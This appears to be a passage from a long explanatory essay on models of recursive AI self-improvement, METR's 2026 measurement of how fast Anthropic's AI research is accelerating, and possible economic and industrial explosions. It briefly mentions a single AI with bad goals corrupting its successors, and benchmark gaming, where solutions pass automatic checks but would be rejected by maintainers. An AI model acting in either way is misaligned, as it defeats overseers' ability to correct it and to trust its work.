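A(t) has a singularity if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

Ability becomes infinite on a finite date only if both the rounds together take a finite time and the gains together have no limit. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could finish infinitely many steps.

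Ord uses two loops to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies ability A by 2^A. This loop has no singularity, because the total time grows without limit. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to ability, but the loop reaches a singularity after about 100 times the length of its first round.

But the loop without the singularity is far more powerful in practice. Starting from 1, its ability grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with more than 600 digits. The other loop gains only about 14 units in its first million rounds. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore doesn't help much in predicting how capable AI would become before some limit stopped it.

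Ord's model normally produces super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity in a finite time, which is unusual in the continuous models. He imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would increase about 1,300-fold in one year and 3 trillion-fold in two. It would still be finite on every date, whereas in the standard equation a growth rate that rises as the AI improves always leads to infinity in a finite time.

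No measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Ord therefore treats measured returns above the threshold as limited evidence. He suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks the time needed to produce each new generation of AI almost certainly has a lower limit. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But he expects such quick improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

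If each round improves AI by the same proportion, a floor produces the four phases in the table. The numbers are invented, with each round making AI 50% better.

| Phase | What happens | Length of a round | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | People do the research | 1 year | 1.5-fold |
| Acceleration | AI takes over and rounds get shorter | Falls from 1 year to 1 month | Rises from 1.5-fold to 130-fold |
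| Machine-speed exponential | Rounds can't get any shorter | 1 month | 130-fold |
| Plateau | Room for improvement runs out | 1 month | Falls towards none |

Growth is super-exponential only in the second phase. Someone who measured the loop then might wrongly conclude that it would keep accelerating. The third phase depends on the assumption that each round brings the same proportional improvement, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't prove. If each round added only a fixed amount, progress at machine speed would be linear.

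Ord's mathematics makes infinite progress less likely, but he worries that even with a constant tenfold speed-up, safety research and public debate would fall behind. Larger jumps between models would leave less chance to learn from the problems of moderately capable ones, and a single AI with bad goals could corrupt all its successors. The leader would also pull away, since a rival three months behind would trail by two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. He suggests that these dangers might justify limits on how much AI can improve in a month, or compulsory pauses when it reaches certain capability levels.

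### Training as a floor

The most obvious limit on the loop's speed is the time it takes to train a model, now about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay in two ways, with quite different results.

The first argument is simple. The note's central guess is that, if models didn't need retraining, software would have to double five times before progress became twice as fast. To keep up, training runs also have to become twice as fast, which a company can achieve by using one more doubling to shorten training instead of making the model smarter. That makes six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

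The second is a spreadsheet model that starts with full automation and a training run of fixed length. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity, which stands in for whatever limit comes first. The bottom row also assumes faster progress at the start.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
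| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

On this estimate, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. The first argument gives a smaller delay because it assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over research. AI has taken over research gradually, which favours the smaller delay, but the largest training runs are still long.

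Shorter training runs are one way around the floor. They are possible only if companies can spread the work over enough chips, and Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if they can't. Without training a new model, companies can also improve an existing one after its initial training, or reduce the compute it needs to run so that the same chips support more AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that selected post-training improvements were equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. If Ord is right that quick gains run out, though, these methods can keep progress going between new models but can't replace new models for long. Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff within hours or days, which Bostrom thought possible, is now very unlikely.

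### Ten years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate these ideas in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. They assume that the stock of chips then stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

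The simulation has four inputs. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 11 orders of magnitude is a factor of 100 billion.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster software progress becomes at the start | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement in software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How many times the pace doubles if the labour doubles (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

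Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With the middle values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. But r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, where it reaches zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 when software is a sixth of the way to its limits, and progress begins to slow.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. The table shows how often the software improved by a given number of years' worth of AI progress at the recent rate.

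| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

These years of progress include gains from both better software and more compute. Davidson and Houlden assume software accounts for half, so getting three years' worth of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

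The 57% depends mostly on the initial jump and much less on the feedback loop. If software progress became eight times as fast and never accelerated again, six years' worth would take nine months. The full model, with every input at its middle value, takes about ten months, because progress speeds up only a little before it slows. The loop matters more for ten years' worth of progress, which would take fifteen months at a constant eightfold speed.

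Evidence for the initial jump is thin. Five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with a typical guess of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to 10 times for software alone. Other methods gave between 15 and 28 times for the same AI workforce. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value as their middle estimate, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

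Estimates of r also depend heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden begin with 1.4 for computer vision. They raise it to 4 because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and because developers keep improving models after the initial training. They then lower it to 1.2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips and for software getting closer to its limits. If they had made only the reductions, r would be about 0.4, and progress would slow from the start.

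Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, put little faith in its exact numbers and list many caveats. It assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. It doesn't describe how AI would find improvements, and it leaves out the possibilities that a radical new method appears or that progress with current methods ends early. Chips would probably keep improving, which makes the results too low. Adding retraining hardly changed the results. When AI's help increased gradually over five years, the chance of fitting ten years' worth of progress into one rose to 32%, although that version also used more favourable values for r and for the distance to the limits.

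The size of "a year of progress" is uncertain, and the figure chosen affects how dramatic an explosion sounds. Davidson and Houlden count a year as a tenfold rise in effective compute, which is the product of the compute used and the efficiency of the software. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the same figure but calls it conservative. It reports that the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and cites an estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, which together make 24-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A thousandfold gain is three years of progress at tenfold a year but only a little over two at 24-fold.

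### How good software could get

Software improvements must have some limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden start with the human brain to estimate how far away that limit is. They assume that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, and that training the first AI to automate all AI research will take about 10^28. If the two are equally capable, the AI learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gap at very roughly 100,000 times.

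Human learning probably isn't the limit either. The table shows the further gains that Davidson and Houlden think possible.

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
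| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these come to between 7,000 and about 90 trillion times, or 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They lowered the upper end to 10 orders of magnitude in case some gains overlap.

The largest item relies on a doubtful comparison between brains and language models. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, and if each second of experience counts as one piece of data, it receives about a billion pieces in 30 years. Under a well-known rule for training language models, a network that size would be trained on 2 million times as much data. If each second counted as 1,000 pieces instead, the gap would be only 2,000-fold. Davidson and Houlden accept that the rule may not apply to brains.

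The estimate's starting point may also be wrong. Kaplan gave 10^26 training operations as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If an AI trained with that much computation could do all the research, it would be only 100 times less efficient than a brain, and the estimated room for improvement would be two orders of magnitude smaller. No model has yet matched human researchers at everything, so the first to do so may need more than 10^26 operations.

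Gains this large would also be unprecedented. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden found was about 100-fold in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains depend on scale, a software explosion on fixed chips could stall far below the theoretical limit.

A lack of data could also stall the loop, since an AI better than any expert would have to make its own training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data.

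### Chips, energy and physics

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adds up the room for improvement in software, chip technology and chip production, the three feedback loops described earlier.

| Source of effective compute | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using solar energy that reaches Earth | 5 | 23 |
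| More chips, using all the sun's energy | 9 more | 32 |

The figure for chips is based on their energy efficiency. The note assumes that chips in 2025 perform about 10^13 operations per joule, and Epoch AI estimates that current methods of making chips could improve this about 200-fold. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If each operation requires ten erasures, a chip could perform up to 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, 3 million times as many as in 2025. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might be more efficient still.

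Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could grow about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could expand the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as many chips of the same kind. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would multiply the energy supply by another billion.

Landauer's limit is the firmest of these ceilings because it follows from physics. The figure for software is mostly guesswork, and the energy figures describe what might be possible after an enormous amount of construction. All are so high that something else would probably stop progress first. Ord lists lower ceilings, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, and the lack of data about skills that people can't put into words. He adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn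 about the world, and might not be able to predict chaotic systems.

Higher ceilings also leave more time for growth to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day, about 100 times the recent pace. Their evidence that physical things can multiply this fast is that a pair of fruit flies can become about 200 adults in eight days. They admit that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run arbitrary programs, and that a chip factory might take longer to copy itself. Growth that fast would also have to be brief, because it would use up all 12 orders of magnitude for software in 40 days, and all 32 in less than four months.

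## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Most of those projections begin when AI can do all the research. In 2026 people still direct the work, so researchers can measure only an early part of the loop, in which AI helps people build better AI. The most thorough measurement is METR's assessment of Anthropic, but it can't show whether the doubled pace it found will keep rising.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

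From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied how Anthropic develops its models. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague with no such connection reviewed that person's work. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

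The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
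| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. But the result depends on the method, and a figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offers two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores less reliable.

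The estimate also depends on models the public has never used. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

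METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So the speedup came mainly from people working with AI.

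### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

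Readers can see the AECI result and argue about how METR calculated it, but they can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is probably the most important part of the assessment for forecasting whether the loop will strengthen, but it is also the part outsiders can judge least, because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it too.

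The full evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about it. METR also acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gave it some reason to be polite. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it seems unlikely that they found one because they were looking for it.

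### From more code to more progress

Anthropic's figures mostly describe how much work AI does. Claude's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The share of research work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI's September figures on how long its agents run also measure activity.

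Some of Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring research skill. The company tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is a large gain, but on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

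Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had been shown how the session ended, rated the model's step above the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The rise is more informative than the 64% figure, because Anthropic chose moments when a person did badly.

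None of these numbers measures how much faster AI itself improves. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa (July 2026) worked out what eight times as much code would imply about researchers' output and concluded that their output had plausibly more than doubled.

In the simplest version of his argument, researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. Output is the square root of code multiplied by other work:

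research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Faster researchers still need compute for their experiments, so by Tadepalli's equation, 2.8 times as much labour makes progress only about 1.8 times as fast if compute is fixed. The table also shows the results if only part of the extra code is useful.

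| Increase in useful code | Increase in researchers' output | Increase in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

Kwa shows that the first row depends surprisingly little on how well code can make up for a shortage of other work, because people change how they spend their time. If extra code were nearly useless without more planning, researchers would move time from coding to planning. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for planning. If extra code were useful by itself, they would spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the same eightfold increase. Overall output rises by a similar amount in both cases.

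Bad or unnecessary code is a bigger problem for the argument. In an early METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers may also build tools and charts they wouldn't have bothered with before, some of which do little for research. If AI code is twice as long as it needs to be and half of the rest has little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to twofold, and the bottom row applies. Anthropic itself writes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

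Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction. She starts with the doubled pace of progress in METR's assessment and works out how much AI must be helping researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She first argues that AI speeds up only the progress that comes from better algorithms. If algorithms and training compute each contribute half, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. She allows for algorithmic progress being two to three times as fast.

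Second, she notes that researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain, which is four to nine times. Finally, faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. This would be like every researcher doing ten days of work each day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which she finds surprisingly close.

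Kwa's 2.8 is far below ten, partly because he counts only help with coding and uses data from the spring. But if 2.8 were the whole gain, algorithmic progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. Total progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast if compute contributed half of it. So either AI had become much more useful by the autumn, or algorithms contribute more of the progress than this calculation assumes, or METR's doubling is partly due to something else. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress supports the second explanation. But even if algorithms contributed everything, Cotra's method would still require labour to speed up about fourfold to explain the doubling.

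### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. First, the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it is plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

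In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the threshold.

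Early in November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it said that it had done so. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Under this wording, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. Anthropic has declared that the threshold applies without confirming that its current models have doubled the pace of its research. METR's result is closer to an observed doubling, but it covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress. The baselines also differ. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy would require a higher pace if Anthropic had improved faster during some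 earlier period. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that it takes further acceleration seriously, but it adds little to METR's evidence about how much acceleration has already happened.

### Why better measurements are hard to get

The easiest way to measure how much AI speeds up people's work is to ask them, but their answers can be badly wrong. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, but people may not have become better at estimating its effect.

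In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers one literal reading of the claim, in which Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff lost all AI help but could each do four hours of work in every hour. That speedup would apply to meetings and thinking as much as to coding. Redwood judged a gain of this size very unlikely. People who report a fourfold gain may be thinking only of the tasks they give to AI, or counting output they wouldn't otherwise have wanted.

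Surveys can also be poorly designed. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have affected the replies. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A randomized trial avoids these problems by comparing work done with and without AI, but trials have become harder to run. When METR (2026) tried to update its results, more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most are probably the most reluctant to give it up, so the trial is likely to understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Recording the time spent on one task is also difficult when a developer has several agents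 working on different tasks at once. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Benchmarks don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they stop working when models approach the top score. Halving a model's mistakes raises its score by twenty points if it starts at 60%, but by only two if it starts at 96%. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to this limit, and METR lists that among the problems with its assessment. On 20 November, METR published the results of its own tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

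A high benchmark score can also exaggerate how useful an AI's work is. METR's *Notes* includes a study of AI solutions that passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. It is therefore risky to treat progress on well-specified tasks as progress in research, where somebody has to build on the result.

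The time horizon can saturate too, although it was meant to help with this problem. People can always devise longer tasks, but testers have to find or create them and learn how long people take to do them. METR could report only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the top of what its tasks could measure. Anthropic calculates that the horizon now doubles every four months instead of every seven. That would be 1.75 times as fast, close to the AECI result, but both measures rely on tasks with clear answers.

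Ord warns that the scale can also mislead. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. It has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 hours, so that is its time horizon. If its chance of a mistake falls to 0.1%, the horizon rises to about 690 hours, and if it never makes such mistakes, the horizon is infinite. The AI has become more reliable without necessarily gaining any new skill, so even an AI with an infinite time horizon might not be able to do all the work of a research laboratory. AI could also change in important ways while its horizon rose at a steady rate, if it were learning skills that the test leaves out.

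### A one-off gain or a self-sustaining loop

AI can double the pace of AI research even when the feedback loop between them is too weak to sustain itself, so a doubling in the first year could be either a one-off gain or the start of an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many researchers think that agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that clears all the low branches in an afternoon brings in a large harvest, but the next day's harvest depends on whether it can reach any higher. AI agents could make many overdue improvements to a company's code in a few months, but the gains could stop when the backlog runs out. Claude made a one-time improvement of this kind in April 2026, when its more than 800 fixes cut one type of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The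 supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, bases its test on "self-sustaining acceleration" rather than the disputed term in its title. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI makes progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This is a stricter standard than METR's comparison, because Anthropic's staff and compute were both growing.

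Cunningham and his colleagues estimate that the loop would meet this standard if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since the first coding agents. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase needed. This shortfall is much smaller than the one Naam estimates, which would require the loop to be five to ten times stronger. Cunningham and his colleagues also find ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing, and their model allows for a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

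These numbers only weakly support any firm conclusion. The 9% figure relies partly on the kind of self-report that has misled researchers before, and it predates METR's assessment. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They list shortages of data and compute that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. AI might also improve at research tasks with clear scores while its other abilities improve more slowly. METR's result is compatible with that because it covers only well-specified tasks.

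Even if progress stopped accelerating and held steady at twice the old pace, AI's contribution would have to keep growing unless staff or compute grew faster than before. Cotra points out that faster progress makes ideas harder to find sooner. Suppose AI research used to need a workforce that doubled every year to keep progress steady. At twice the pace, it would need one that quadrupled every year. If a company could only double its staff each year, AI's help would also have to double every year to keep the pace from falling.

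*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI speeding up AI research with the growing difficulty of that research, using a reproduction number similar to k in a nuclear chain reaction. Above 1, the feedback outweighs the difficulty. Progress can be very fast while the number is below 1, for example because a company is buying many more chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, especially if each cycle of improvement takes months.

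AI companies already have much of the data that would help tell these cases apart. Cunningham and his colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With the first two, outsiders could check whether progress was accelerating faster than its inputs could explain. The third would be more useful than the share of code AI writes, since one good idea can matter more than a large amount of code.

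The figures would need to cover several generations of models. If the current pace comes from a one-off gain, each new model should add less to research productivity than the last, even when its benchmark scores rise by as much. In a self-sustaining loop, productivity would rise by more than about 15% for each point on the index, and would keep doing so after the easy fixes had run out. The companies would also need to report how long each generation took, because for some time a strong loop with a two-year cycle could look weaker than a weak loop with a one-month cycle.

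## Would faster AI transform the physical economy?

Anthropic could double the pace of its AI research without any farm or factory producing more. An intelligence explosion would make the world strange only if better AI also changed life outside the lab, which an explosion doesn't guarantee. Economic growth is a rough test of that change, because it measures what people make and buy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US growth has held steady at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Anything growing at that rate doubles every 35 years. Electricity, cars and computers all spread during those 150 years without changing the rate for long.

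### When more people meant faster growth

Growth has accelerated before, as more people improved farming and better farming fed more people. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models this loop by assuming that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that population grows as fast as technology allows. An invention costs the same to develop however many people use it, so a larger population improves its technology faster. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. This is the equation dA/dt = kA^p from the first section, where A is population and p is 2, so population in the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

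The table compares the line that Kremer fitted to his data with how fast population grew in the years after each date.

| Year | World population | Yearly growth on Kremer's line | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
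| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kremer drew the line through these same figures and the ancient ones are very uncertain. His second test doesn't depend on them. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. By 1500, the places with more land, and so more people at the start, had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, where people had no boomerangs or bone needles. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Five places are a small sample, and they differed in more than size, but the order fits the theory.

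In 1960 three engineers extended the curve and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, because people had fewer children as they grew richer. This ended the feedback loop in which more output led to more people.

### Workers that money can buy

AI could restore this link, since a company that wants more AI workers can buy more chips. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers what would happen if AI could replace people in most or all work. The paper defines growth as explosive when world output in one year is at least 30% above its previous peak. At 30% a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years.

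Their main argument resembles the one about r in software research, but for a whole economy:

output = A × K^d

Here A is the level of technology, and K is everything that investment can add to, which now includes workers. The exponent d measures how much output rises when K does. Growth accelerates if r + d is above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy, which imply that r is about 0.32. Growth from research alone would therefore slow down, because 0.32 is far below 1. But with investment included, growth accelerates if d is above 0.68, which means that doubling all the machines, buildings and AI workers raises output by more than about 60%. If a second factory with a second set of workers makes as much as the first, doubling everything raises output by 100%. But there may be less land, ore or electricity available for the second factory.

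Explosive growth might not need new technology. If an AI worker needs as much computing as the human brain does, by one central estimate, it would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, an economy that invested 20% of its income, a share many Western countries have saved, could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing. With a higher one, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its income to grow that fast. The calculation also leaves out the price of robot bodies. The price of computing, though, was halving about every two and a half years.

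Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One strength of their argument is that ordinary growth models predict explosive growth once an economy can produce workers. But those models have only ever described economies that could not produce workers.

### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart of AI improving its own software. Robots and factories build more robots and factories, so production grows as fast as the machines can copy themselves.

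A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a price of $100,000 and still estimates a return of 200% a year, with payback in under six months. If owners spent the earnings on more robots, the number of robots could double within months.

But a robot also needs steel, motors, chips, electricity and a building to work in, which also have to be produced. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, accounts for this using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and power that go into a ton of aluminium. He replaces human workers with machines, keeps the production methods of 2017, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand.

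| What grows | Assumption | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| An economy at the usual US rate | 2% a year | 35 years |
| An economy at the threshold for explosive growth | 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| A fully automated economy | It reinvests as much as it can | About 1 year |
| The same economy | Construction takes time | Well under 2 years |
| The same economy | It reinvests half its output | 20 months |
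| The stock of robots | Robots pay only for more robots | Months |

The automated economy grows faster mainly because reinvesting is more worthwhile. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since a new factory is no use without people to staff it. Mining is only about 1% of output, so growth would barely slow even if minerals became much more expensive. Oil would run short, and giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

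Total production would take several years to double from its 2026 level. Investors would first compete for scarce machine tools and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive. Electricity supply would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

Binder's estimates of the industrial explosion are the best available because they are based on what real industries use. But they are maximums, because the economy he models has no disputes over land or planning permission, and nobody in it builds the wrong factory. He also assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot. That is plausible, because some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical design, require spatial reasoning. But robotics has lagged behind other uses of AI, and if that continued, cheap AI office work would not start the explosion.

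### The slowest part sets the pace

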